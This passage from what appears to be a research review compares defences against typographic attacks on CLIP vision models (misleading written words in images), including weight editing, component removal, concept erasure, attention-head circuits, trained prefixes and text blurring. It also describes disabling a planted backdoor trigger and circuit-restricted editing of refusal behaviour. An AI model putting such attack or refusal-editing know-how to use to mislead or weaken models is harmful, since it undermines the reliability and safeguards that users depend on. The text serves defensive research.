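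### Rewriting a rule from one example

PAINT trains on a whole dataset. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues edited a classifier's weights using a single pair of images. They treat a layer as a memory that turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. To make a classifier treat snowy roads like ordinary ones, they took a photograph of a police van on a road and replaced the road with snow. They then changed one layer so that the key for snow produces the value for road:

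W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ.

Here d is the main direction of the snow keys, C summarises how the layer's other inputs vary, and an optimiser finds the vector Λ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ makes the edit smaller along directions in which the other inputs vary a lot.

Suppose a layer passes pairs of numbers through unchanged, the key for snow is (0, 2), and the value for road is (2, 0). If C is the identity matrix, the edit with d = (0, 1) and Λ = (1, −1) gives a layer that turns (p, q) into (p + q, 0). The key for snow now gives (2, 0), the value for road. An input with no snow, such as (3, 0), stays the same. A mixed input such as (3, 1) becomes (4, 0), so the side effects depend on how much other concepts overlap with the edited one.

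The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, although the example showed only a police van. Among 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, a net loss of three images. Santurkar and colleagues also edited a convolutional CLIP model to treat the written word "iPod" as a blank space. Editing with one example, either a labelled teapot or a can opener with typed text, corrected every error in their small test. But the edit targets a word chosen in advance, and they don't report whether it prevents errors caused by other words.

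Ordinary fine-tuning on the same single example did not help with snow. It corrected many of the "iPod" errors, but only with carefully chosen settings, and it tended to make the model worse at other things, such as recognising real iPods. In a larger test with artificially altered images, such as cars with wooden wheels, edits based on three examples often corrected more than 20% of the errors in other classes. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it fixed.

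This apparent evidence against training mainly concerns training on very little data. PAINT's fine-tuning used many scenes and words, and Santurkar and colleagues' baselines did not include weight averaging. Someone with only one example should probably edit, but there is less reason to edit if they can generate thousands. The editing method also doesn't require a circuit, since Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer by validation accuracy. In their larger test, they got better results by applying the edit to the whole image than by restricting it to the region that shows the concept.

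### Predicting what removal will do

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use components without tracing how they connect. Their method, COAR, sets random groups of components to zero, records how the answer changes, and fits a linear regression. For a given image, it predicts

margin ≈ b + (sum of the scores w of all components left on).

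The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. With b = 0.5 and three components that score 2, 1 and −4, the predicted margin is −0.5, which means a wrong answer. Removing the third component raises the predicted margin to 3.5.

To edit the model, Shah and colleagues compute the scores for a few target images, whose answers they want to change, and a few reference images, whose answers should stay the same. For each component they calculate

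τ = (mean w on targets − mean w on references) / √(s²(T)/n(T) + s²(R)/n(R)),

where s² is the variance of the scores in each group and n the number of images. This is the statistic from an ordinary t-test. A very negative τ marks a component that hurts the target images much more than the reference images, so removing it should help. To make the model worse at something, they remove the components with the highest τ instead.

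They tested the edits on convolutional networks, where each component is one filter:

| Goal | Filters removed | Accuracy on the target | Reported side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% → 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Raise the worst group, Waterbirds | 210 of 22,720 | 64% → 83% | No loss of average accuracy |
| Raise the worst group, CelebA | 26 of 22,720 | 47% → 85% | 5% drop in test accuracy |
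| Disable a planted trigger | 25 of 2,306 | 37% → 84% | At most 1 point on images without the trigger |

For the last row, Shah and colleagues planted a blue square in half of the training images of aeroplanes, so that the square alone made the model answer "airplane". They also used synthetic typographic attacks to choose components to remove from CLIP, which raised its accuracy on photographs of real attacks from 54% to 86%. They needed only 20 labelled training images for each group in Waterbirds and CelebA. The Waterbirds result isn't comparable with Joseph and colleagues' 37%, because Shah and colleagues started from a model trained on Waterbirds.

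The regression takes a lot of computation, requiring 100,000 partly disabled versions of a ResNet-50 and 200,000 of a vision transformer. But it captures effects that testing components one by one misses. When Shah and colleagues removed random sets of 5% of the ResNet-50's filters, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the true effects, compared with 0.34 for adding up the effects of removing each filter alone. That baseline resembles activation patching, so the result supports Hanna and colleagues' warning about scoring parts of a model independently.

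COAR's scores don't explain what the 26 CelebA filters detect or how they interact. That matters little to someone who only wants the edit, provided the validation images resemble those the model will be used on. Shah and colleagues think removal is probably not the most effective way to edit a model, and suggest combining their scores with fine-tuning.

### Turning features into weight changes

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, a paper accepted for the 2026 ICLR conference, starts from sparse features and ends with new weights. He trains an SAE on the last activation before the classifier, picks a feature, and rescales the classifier's weights:

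w′(i,j) = w(i,j) · max(0, 1 − α·|c(j)|).

Here w(i,j) is the weight connecting the j-th number of the activation to class i, c(j) is the feature's weight on that number in the SAE's decoder, and α is the strength. Replacing the minus sign with a plus enhances the feature.

As written, the factor is the same for every class, so one could multiply the j-th number of each activation by that factor, without changing the weights, and the model would give exactly the same answers. Editing weights therefore differs from steering here only in that the edited model needs no extra code when it runs. The edit also doesn't remove the feature's direction cleanly, since it weakens every number the feature uses, including those it shares with other features.

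Flovik defines a critical suppression strength, α(crit), at which a class's logit, leaving out its constant bias term, falls to zero. For small α it is approximately

α(crit) ≈ z/R, with z = Σ w(j)x(j) and R = Σ |c(j)|w(j)x(j).

Suppose two numbers contribute 6 and 4 to the logit, and the feature's weights on them are 0.5 and 0.25. Then z = 10, R = 3 + 1 = 4, and the estimate is 2.5. But the first contribution reaches zero at α = 2 and can't fall further, while the second reaches zero only at α = 4. The true threshold is therefore 4, so the formula's estimate is too low.

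In ResNet-18, the exact threshold agreed well with the strength at which accuracy on the class fell to 50%. In ViT-B/16, accuracy fell to 50% well before the logit reached zero. A model stops predicting a class as soon as another class has a higher logit, even if the first class's logit is still positive, so α(crit) can overstate how robust a transformer's answers are.

Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero in both models, with little effect on the other nine classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ResNet-18 showed larger side effects. The test is easy, though, because lowering the church class's bias could also make a classifier forget churches, without any SAE. Steering with the same feature worked about as well as suppressing it, as did ROME, a weight edit that Flovik adapted from language models.

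His experiment with a "tower" feature is more informative. Suppressing it made the model worse at recognising petrol pumps, some of which look like columns, but largely didn't affect churches. It also made the model slightly better at recognising chainsaws. The experiment gives a reason to look at features before editing, but also shows that a feature's name doesn't predict all the effects of an edit.

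### Erasing a concept with a guarantee

None of these methods comes with a proof that the unwanted information is gone. *LEACE* (2023) provides one, but only for linear predictors, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, plus a constant. Suppose the activations fall into two groups, such as images with and without writing. If the groups have the same mean activation, no linear predictor can predict the group better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss (the family that includes the usual training losses). The converse also holds, and equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the group label.

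One direction of the proof follows from the convexity of the loss. With a convex loss, a reader's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. If both groups have the same mean, the reader can therefore do no better than a guess that ignores the input.

LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, in terms of average squared distance. For two groups, the formula reduces to

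x′ = x − (a·(x − μ))·v, with a = Σ⁻¹v / (v·Σ⁻¹v),

where v is the difference between the group means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the same v that steering uses. In the earlier toy example, LEACE turns both the attacked image at (3, 5) and its clean version at (3, 2) into (3, 3.5), and it turns the other pair, (1, 3) and (1, 2), into (1, 2.5). It replaces the second number with the value that the first number predicts. Directional ablation without the ReLU would set the second number to zero in every case, which also makes the means equal but changes the activations more.

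*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one direction when there are two groups. With more groups, it can remove up to one fewer direction than there are groups, so erasing information about which of 100 words appears in a picture could mean removing 99 directions.

The guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy. Consider one group with nine activations at −1 and one at 9, and another with ten at 0. Both means are zero, yet a cutoff at −0.5 sorts 19 of the 20 correctly. Convex losses penalize this cutoff heavily for the single activation at 9, but accuracy counts it as only one error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about measures based on ranking. This limit matters for CLIP, which picks the label with the highest score. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything that reads the activations nonlinearly, including the MLP blocks in later layers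 if the erasure happens early in a model.

Equal means overall also don't imply equal means within each class. Writing could push activations one way for dogs and the opposite way for cats, and the two shifts would cancel. An experiment in *LEACE* probably shows the effect of such differences within classes. *LEACE* erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. For a classifier trained before the erasure, the average gap between men and women in how often it recognised the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. This reversed about two thirds of the improvement, although no linear reader could predict gender overall.

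A guarantee of erasure also does not limit the damage to everything else. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older method that satisfies the same condition raised it to 3.24, while erasing random directions had no measurable effect. Most of the older method's effect was therefore damage that the erasure did not require. *LEACE* calls for tests of whether erasing narrower concepts changes behaviour in the expected way.

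### Labels, overfitting and the off switch

The usual objection to trained methods is that they need labelled examples of the failure. These are easy to make for typographic attacks, because anyone with labelled photographs can paste words onto them. The objection is more serious for failures that nobody has noticed or knows how to generate. Some circuit methods also need labels. Dyslexify's search uses labelled images to decide which heads to keep, and COAR needs labels to compute its margins. Liu and colleagues' selection method has the advantage of not needing labels, but someone still has to know that text is the problem and add it to the images.

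Overfitting is the stronger objection to training. A model can learn to rely on any regularity in the examples, including the font, the position of the text or the set of classes, and a lower training loss doesn't show which one it learned. A search over a few hundred heads can overfit in fewer ways. But PAINT was trained on synthetic text and also worked on real notes on objects with new class names, so trained defences don't always overfit like this.

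An inference-time intervention can also be turned off, or applied only to suspicious images, which helps when the same model has to read a street sign in one picture and ignore a sticker in the next. But lasting edits can be adjusted or undone too. A user of PAINT can keep the original weights and change α without retraining, and a user of Defense-Prefix can leave out the extra word. For some users, permanence is an advantage. Flovik recommends it where a regulator needs to check one fixed model, since nobody can then forget to switch the correction on.

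## Which methods best resist misleading text in images

Misleading text is the only problem on which researchers have tried circuits, sparse features and training. Several groups have tested their methods on the same photographs, but their results are not fully comparable because each group chose its own models, tuned its own method and compared it with only one or a few others.

### The four test sets

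Three of the four common test sets contain photographs of everyday objects, typically with a wrong word on a sticky note. The largest of the three, RTA-100, has 1,000 images in 100 categories. Azuma and Matsui made it because they thought the two existing sets were too small. One of those, by Materzyńska and colleagues, has 171 images in 19 categories, though some researchers use a version with 180 images. Later papers call it Disentangling. The other, by Ilharco and colleagues, has 110 images and is called PAINT, the same name as their training method.

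Liu and colleagues made the fourth set, IN-100-Text, from 5,000 ImageNet-100 validation images. An image-editing model added the name of a wrong class next to the object in one of seven styles, including a neon sign, a street sign, an engraved metal plate and a watermark. The median edit changed 11.5% of the pixels. The added text looks more like part of the scene than pasted letters do, although the model sometimes garbled it.

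In all four sets, the model picks from a list of candidate labels. For the photographs, Azuma and Matsui's list includes both the objects and the words written on the notes, so the model can always choose the written word instead of the object. A different list would give different scores.

Small test sets can't reliably rank methods with similar scores. In their November follow-up, Liu and colleagues resampled the images to estimate how much their defence's measured gain could vary by chance. The 95% margins were about 1 point either way on IN-100-Text, 2 to 3 on RTA-100, 7 on Disentangling and 7 to 9 on PAINT. For their label-free method, 19 of 20 gains (five models on four test sets) remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, with ViT-L on PAINT the exception. There is therefore little doubt that the defence works, but a difference of a few points between two defences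 on PAINT could easily be due to chance.

### Trained defences and sparse features

Azuma and Matsui ran the first broad comparison in 2023, using CLIP's ViT-B/32. It covers only trained methods, but it is the only comparison here that includes fine-tuning the image network. The last column is an average over ten ordinary datasets with text pasted onto the images:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling | Pasted text |
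|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 50.0% | 43.3% | 34.6% |
| Learned projection | 57.6% | 55.5% | 77.8% | 37.4% |
| Fine-tuning with averaged weights | 53.6% | 58.2% | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Defense-Prefix | 58.0% | 63.6% | 71.9% | 44.2% |

Each method does best on some tests. The projection does best on the Disentangling dataset, which the projection's developers also made, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary images far more than the other two methods did. Fine-tuning does best on images with pasted text, which resemble its training images, but helps much less on photographs. Azuma and Matsui conclude that their prefix is more robust to changes in how the text looks.

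Part of the prefix's gain may not come from learning to resist text. Azuma and Matsui trained a prefix only to leave the answers on clean images unchanged, without penalising errors on attacked ones. Average accuracy on the three sets of photographs still rose from 46.8% to 51.2%, about a quarter of the full method's gain.

The comparison also put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because averaging weights works less well in small models such as ViT-B/32. Ilharco and colleagues gained 41 points on the PAINT photographs with their largest model, more than any head-based method gained on that set in the comparisons below. The models and starting accuracies differ, so this doesn't prove that fine-tuning is better, but the later comparisons leave out what may be the strongest trained defence.

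Joseph and colleagues added sparse features in 2025. They suppressed features that respond to text in the last layer of a ViT-B/32, at a cost of 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet images:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Joseph and colleagues describe their result on PAINT as better than the state of the art, but a one-point difference on PAINT amounts to about one photograph. The methods are tied on the first two sets. On Disentangling, the prefix leads by about seven photographs, which could also be due to chance.

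The two methods are easy to combine because the prefix changes only the text input and the SAE changes only the image network. If they corrected different errors, the combination should clearly beat either one alone, but it does so only on Disentangling, where it classifies about nine more photographs correctly.

It is risky to compare scores across papers, because even the undefended scores differ widely. Both groups used a CLIP model of the same size, but without any defence it scored 66% on RTA-100 for Joseph and colleagues and 47% for Azuma and Matsui, whose best defence reached only 58%. The 19-point gap between the undefended scores could come from different training data, candidate labels or prompts, and it is larger than most of the gains that either group reports.

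### Attention heads against a trained prefix

Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify, which switches off attention heads, with Defense-Prefix on ViT-L. The last three columns give accuracy on ordinary images:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling | ImageNet-100 | Food | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 79.8% | 90.5% | 36.4% |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.2% | 71.8% | 82.8% | 81.7% | 89.8% | 32.9% |
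| Dyslexify | 71.0% | 76.4% | 60.6% | 79.5% | 89.3% | 34.6% |

Dyslexify scores higher than the prefix on two of the three attacked sets, but which method is better overall depends on how the sets are weighted. The prefix has the higher average when each set counts equally, 72.3% to 69.3%. Dyslexify does better when each photograph counts equally, with about 903 correct answers out of 1,290 against 850, because RTA-100 is much larger than the other two sets.

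The 22-point gap on Disentangling is too large to be due to chance. It seems to be specific to this model, since Dyslexify raised accuracy on the same set by 31 points in ViT-B and only 10 in ViT-L. Nobody has explained why. The set has only 19 categories, so a few objects or words that the circuit handles badly could account for much of the gap.

Dyslexify is usually faster to set up. On the same graphics card, its search took about a quarter as long as training the prefix for ViT-B and about 60% as long for ViT-H. For ViT-L, the two took about the same time. Dyslexify also needs little memory, and a 24 GB card was enough to run it on all five models.

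Liu and colleagues ran the widest comparison, covering five models from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. It includes their own method, which scores heads by what they pass on from text patches. The averages are:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling | IN-100-Text | ImageNet-100, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 54.8% | 51.3% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
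| Dyslexify, rerun with less data | 67.0% | 70.1% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Dyslexify, original circuits | 68.5% | 72.2% | 70.7% | – | 81.0% |
| Liu and colleagues' head selection | 71.7% | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

All the defences keep accuracy on ordinary images within about half a point of the undefended average, so the method of Liu and colleagues doesn't seem to gain its lead by recognising ordinary images less well. It beats the rerun of Dyslexify by about 6 points on average. Its lead on the three sets of photographs is smaller, between 4 and 5 points, when compared with the original circuits, which Hufe and colleagues found with the full training set. The smaller figure is fairer for someone who can run the longer search.

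RTA-100 gives the firmest evidence for head-based methods, because it is the largest set of photographs. The original Dyslexify circuits and the heads chosen by Liu and colleagues both beat the prefix there in all five models. Disentangling shows how much the ranking can depend on the model:

| Model | None | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify, original | Liu and colleagues' head selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
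| ViT-B | 52.2% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 88.3% |
| ViT-L | 51.7% | 77.2% | 60.6% | 68.3% |
| ViT-H | 46.1% | 67.2% | 72.2% | 82.2% |
| ViT-g | 58.3% | 60.0% | 67.2% | 81.7% |
| ViT-bigG | 48.3% | 50.0% | 68.3% | 72.8% |

All three methods do well in ViT-B, and the trained prefix does best in ViT-L. In the two largest models, including ViT-bigG, the prefix gains less than 2 points, while the heads chosen by Liu and colleagues gain more than 23. Results from one model therefore aren't enough to judge how well training works on this set.

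Some of the circuits' advantage in large models may come from poor tuning of the prefix rather than a weakness of training itself. Azuma and Matsui developed the prefix on small models, where they found that one learned word worked better than two or three and chose the weights in the training loss. A larger model may need more learned words, different weights or longer training, and neither of the later comparisons reports a search for better settings.

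When a method stops a model from naming the written word, the model doesn't always give the right answer instead. With Liu and colleagues' method, ViT-H named the written word on 14.4% of RTA-100 images, down from 42.0%. That is a fall of 27.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 22.8 points because the share of other wrong answers roughly doubled, from 4.6% to 9.4%.

The same group's method appears to have a wider lead over Dyslexify in their November follow-up, but part of the change comes from lower scores for Dyslexify. Dyslexify averages 67.6% on Disentangling in the earlier paper and 63.7% in the follow-up, and its score with ViT-g fell from 75.6% to 64.4%. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Evidently, one group's results for the same method can differ between runs by more than the gap between rival methods.

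The follow-up also didn't test all the methods on the same images. Its percentages for the group's own methods are consistent with a 160-image version of Disentangling and all 110 PAINT photographs, while those for Dyslexify and the prefix are consistent with 180 and 103. This probably didn't help the group's methods on Disentangling, since the undefended models scored lower on the smaller version (45.6% on average, against 51.3% on the larger one). The earlier paper gives a cleaner comparison because it seems to have used the same images for all the defences it ran.

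The follow-up's trained dictionaries don't seem to make the defence stronger either. Its two versions reached 69.9% and 70.8% on RTA-100, and 75.3% and 76.7% on IN-100-Text. The earlier method, which uses random directions and requires no training, reached 71.7% on RTA-100 and 77.0% on IN-100-Text. The dictionaries may help explain what the heads do, but someone who only wants the defence can skip them.

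### Blurring the text

A much simpler defence is to remove the text from the picture before the model sees it. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-100 images with pasted text. They used an off-the-shelf text detector to find the writing and blurred only those regions. The accuracies on the attacked images were:

| Model | No defence | Text blurred | Dyslexify | Both |
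|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 75.1% | 72.2% | 74.3% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 80.0% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 80.8% | 78.6% | 80.5% |

Blurring beat Dyslexify in every model, by 2 to 11 points. On average, it recovered about 85% of the accuracy lost to the text, compared with 69% for Dyslexify. Blurring changed accuracy on clean images by less than 0.3 points in every model.

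The result is especially unfavorable to the circuit because Hufe and colleagues chose Dyslexify's heads using training images with the same kind of pasted text, which gave it an advantage here. Adding Dyslexify to blurring didn't help either, which suggests that most of the errors left after blurring come from something other than text that those heads could suppress. These errors may occur because the text, or the blur that replaces it, hides part of the object.

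Pasted words in three common fonts are also about the easiest case for a text detector. A handwritten note at an angle, or letters engraved in metal, would be harder to find, and any word the detector misses keeps its full effect on the model. Hufe and colleagues report the blurring test only for pasted text, and Liu and colleagues don't include blurring in their comparison. Liu and colleagues' method beat the Dyslexify rerun by about 4 points on IN-100-Text, and blurring beat Dyslexify by about 4 points on pasted text. Those margins come from different images and different versions of Dyslexify, so they can't show whether blurring or Liu and colleagues' method would do better.

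Hufe and colleagues defend their approach by noting that text detection has to run on every image, while Dyslexify adds no computation once someone has found the heads. This matters for a system that processes millions of pictures. They also argue that blurring teaches researchers nothing about the model, which is a reason to study circuits but doesn't help someone choose a defence. As a defence, any intervention inside the model should have to beat detecting the text and blurring it, and so far only one group has reported that comparison.

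### The methods still missing

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared circuits, SAE features, plain activation steering and fine-tuning on the same model with equal tuning effort for each. The existing tables support the narrower conclusion that switching off well-chosen heads usually matches or beats one trained prefix at similar accuracy on clean images, with ViT-L as the main exception.

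It is less clear how well sparse features resist misleading text. Liu and colleagues left the SAE method of Joseph and colleagues out of their comparison because they couldn't get suitable code. There isn't enough evidence for their suggestion that, without an analysis of circuits, SAE steering levels off at about the performance of the prefix. Joseph and colleagues tested the defence on one small model, and in small models the circuit methods are also only slightly better than the prefix. They also intervened only in the last layer, although middle layers had worked best when they suppressed hair colour. SAE features might do much better in a large model or at an earlier layer.

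The evidence on plain directions is even thinner. In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues tried to find the patches that contain writing by using a single average text direction in each head. This located the patches poorly, scoring between 0.37 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and did not restore accuracy under attack. Probes for individual dictionary features scored between 0.74 and 0.92. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to many features responding to particular words, so that averaging them blurs the signal. This is evidence against using one direction as a text detector inside a head, but the experiment didn't test removing one or more directions from the whole residual stream, which is the method that the case for steering without a circuit depends on.

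Vi-CD, which steers along selected connections, can't be placed in any of these tables. Żukowska and colleagues tested it with OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet pictures with overlaid text, and their main measure is the attack success rate. They tuned the steering to reduce that rate by a set amount, so the reduction can't be compared with the accuracy gains above. Their accuracy figures are also hard to compare, because choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is harder than choosing among 100. Running Vi-CD on RTA-100 would remove these obstacles. However, its circuits seem to be specific to single attack words, so it would first need one circuit that works for many words, or a way to recognise the word.

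## Whether finding a circuit tells you where to intervene

A faithful circuit can produce a behaviour without the rest of the model, so Zhang and colleagues describe circuits as minimally sufficient subnetworks. Removing the behaviour requires intervening on components that are necessary for it, and a sufficient circuit may not contain any. Żukowska and colleagues argue that because the attack circuit is faithful, suppressing the attack direction along its edges stops the attack from spreading to later components. That doesn't follow, because a model may have two paths that can each produce the behaviour. A circuit containing only one of them can be faithful, but suppressing that path leaves the other intact.

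### Two paths to the same answer

Suppose a model has two paths, A and B, which each compute 5, and its output is the larger of the two numbers. Switching off a path sets it to 0. The last column of the table describes a second model, whose output is the smaller number:

| Paths left on | Output, taking the larger | Output, taking the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 5 |
| A only | 5 | 0 |
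| B only | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A circuit can be sufficient for a model's output without being necessary for it, and vice versa. Suppose either of two components, A or B, can produce the output. A alone preserves the output, so it is a perfectly faithful circuit, but removing it changes nothing because B remains. If a model instead needs both A and B, removing A destroys the output, but A can't produce it alone.

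Removing either path alone changes nothing in the first model, so both searches that researchers have used against misleading text in vision transformers would fail on it. Vi-CD would keep one path and return a faithful circuit, but switching that circuit off would have no effect. Dyslexify tests removal directly, so it would find neither path.

A simple check is to run the model without the circuit. If the rest of the model still produces the behaviour, there is a second route. In the toy model, the rest would recover all of the behaviour. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) reports this check for circuits in language models, where the rest of the model recovered almost none of it.

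Redundancy interferes with suppressing a component more than with amplifying it. Removing A doesn't change the first model's output, but raising A from 5 to 8 changes the output to 8. Evidence that amplifying a component changes the answer is therefore not enough to support a defence against written words, because such a defence has to suppress something.

### Redundancy and compensation in real models

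Similar tasks can differ in how concentrated their circuits are. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports two tasks in which a language model keeps track of a changing state. In both, one or two directions were enough to edit the state. In one task, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the other, no single component removed more than 24%, and cutting a route of four connections removed 69%. A few directions can therefore be enough to edit a state even when the circuit is spread out, and steering by direction should have its biggest advantage in such cases.

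Żukowska and colleagues think redundancy explains why repeated searches in vision models return somewhat different circuits. But steering along one circuit cut attack success by about 90%, and if the alternatives were fully independent routes, the attack should still have worked through the others. Either the alternatives share the most important connections, or the steering also affected connections outside the circuit, which their description doesn't rule out. In either case, the evidence that these connections are necessary comes from the steering result, not from the circuit's faithfulness.

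Removing a component can also change what later ones do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from language models and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might have explained the compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect on ordinary text when single attention heads were removed, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

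Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simple explanation. They studied four language models judging whether statements are true, and found that one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this core signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (the signal for the opposite statement). The contribution of a later unit then followed a straight line:

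E(λ) = own + γλ.

In a toy case, the core contributes 6λ to the verdict and a later unit contributes 1 − 3λ (own = 1, γ = −3), where λ is 1 normally and 0 when the core signal is removed. The verdict is normally 6 − 2 = 4. Removing the core signal leaves 0 + 1 = 1, so the verdict falls by 3 instead of 6. The fall is smaller because the later unit was already subtracting 3 in response to the core signal, and that subtraction stops when the signal is removed. This can look as if the later unit is compensating for the damage.

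Of the 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted to the results at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. The response levelled off past full inversion, so the linear relationship holds only within the normal range of activations. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of opposing units may be lower among other units.

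If this explanation is right, one could estimate compensation before removing anything. The size of γ correlated with how strongly the fixed weights connect a unit to the core, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Nobody seems to have tested the law in a vision transformer, but the joint removals by Shah and colleagues suggest that components interact strongly in vision models too.

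### Editing facts in the wrong place

The best-known evidence against using localization to choose where to intervene comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023). In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they asked whether the place where a language model stores a fact is the best place to change it.

The researchers located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, complete sentences, such as one naming the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" made the right answer, "Seattle", very unlikely. They then copied the representations from a few neighbouring layers of the normal run into the noisy run. The more this raised the probability of "Seattle", the more information about the fact those layers carried.

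Hase and colleagues edited facts mainly with ROME, which rewrites the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME edits an early-to-middle layer by default, partly because causal tracing effects were strongest there on average. Hase and colleagues tested whether the tracing effect for each fact predicted how well the edit worked, using 652 facts and nine layers. The correlation was −0.13 at ROME's default layer and about zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

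Those two percentages make the case look slightly stronger than it is. ROME's average scores were above 96% of the maximum in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from failures in the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, where success varied more. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

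Another goal was to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is the closest match to suppressing a misleading word. Tracing was no more useful for this goal. It helped most with restoring the right answer from a noisy prompt, because that task copies the tracing procedure. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

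Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in others. This resembles raising A to 8 in the toy model, where a strong enough new signal overrides the old one regardless of its source. Training a layer to lower an answer's probability could work similarly, by adding a signal against the answer instead of deleting the signal for it.

Hase and colleagues point out that tracing may still correctly show where the model carries information, even if that differs from where to edit. Tracing also helped show which word's representation to edit, since ROME works better on the last word of the subject than on other words. Their experiments used short factual prompts, two older models and whole MLP layers, which are much coarser than a circuit.

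Causal tracing measures only sufficiency, because it restores a representation and checks whether the answer returns. But the result also held for locations found by setting representations to zero, which tests necessity. So even a location that matters for the answer need not be the best place to edit. A more detailed account of the mechanism might still predict whether an edit succeeds where location alone doesn't.

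### The same location with different results

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, tested this on language models' sign errors, where a long calculation is right except for a minus where a plus belongs. They collected these errors from five models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. In every model, the layers that contributed most to the written sign were mostly in the last quarter of the network.

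In Llama 3.3 70B, subtracting a single "sign direction" from the residual stream corrected 13 of 14 integration errors where the model had wrongly written a minus. These problems had not been used to find the direction. The same subtraction flipped between 24% and 70% of errors in Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small, depending on the model and task, but almost none in Phi-4. Random directions had no effect, and neither did subtracting the sign direction at control layers.

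The explanation for Phi-4 is redundancy. It writes the sign across about 15 layers, and the wrong sign typically leads the right one by 17.8 logits, several times more than in the other models. Agarwal and colleagues also distinguish layers that always push for a minus from layers that strengthen whichever sign the model is already writing. In Qwen, an always-minus layer works against a "rescue" layer that pushes for a plus, and errors occur when the rescue layer's push is too weak. They conclude that the mechanism, not the location, indicates whether steering will work.

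Someone who had measured the spread and the margin could have guessed that Phi-4 would resist steering. This is the best available defence of circuit analysis against the result of Hase and colleagues, but it rests on five models, only one of which resisted. The controls also show that where steering worked, both the direction and the layer mattered.

Subtracting the direction controls which sign the model writes, not whether the sign is right. At the strength that corrected wrong minus signs, it also replaced correct minus signs with wrong signs. In Llama it changed none of the 72 correct plus signs, but in Mistral-Small it damaged every group of answers. Subtracting a direction for a written word could have the same defect and also suppress evidence for the real object.

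Trying a weak version of the intervention first takes less effort than working out the mechanism. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) combines evidence about location with the response to a weak intervention to predict the benefit and side effects of stronger ones. The method then selects one strength or no intervention. So far it is a proof of concept in language models, but the same trial would be easy to run on a set of attacked images.

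### Training only the circuit

A circuit could also tell a researcher which weights to train. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tried this for the way language models refuse requests. They used EAP-IG, the gradient method of Hanna and colleagues, to score parts of the MLP blocks, and chose the highest-scoring parts in each layer. They trained two copies of the model towards opposite behaviours, updating only the chosen weights, usually less than 5% of the total. The edit is the difference between the two copies, multiplied by a strength and added to the original model:

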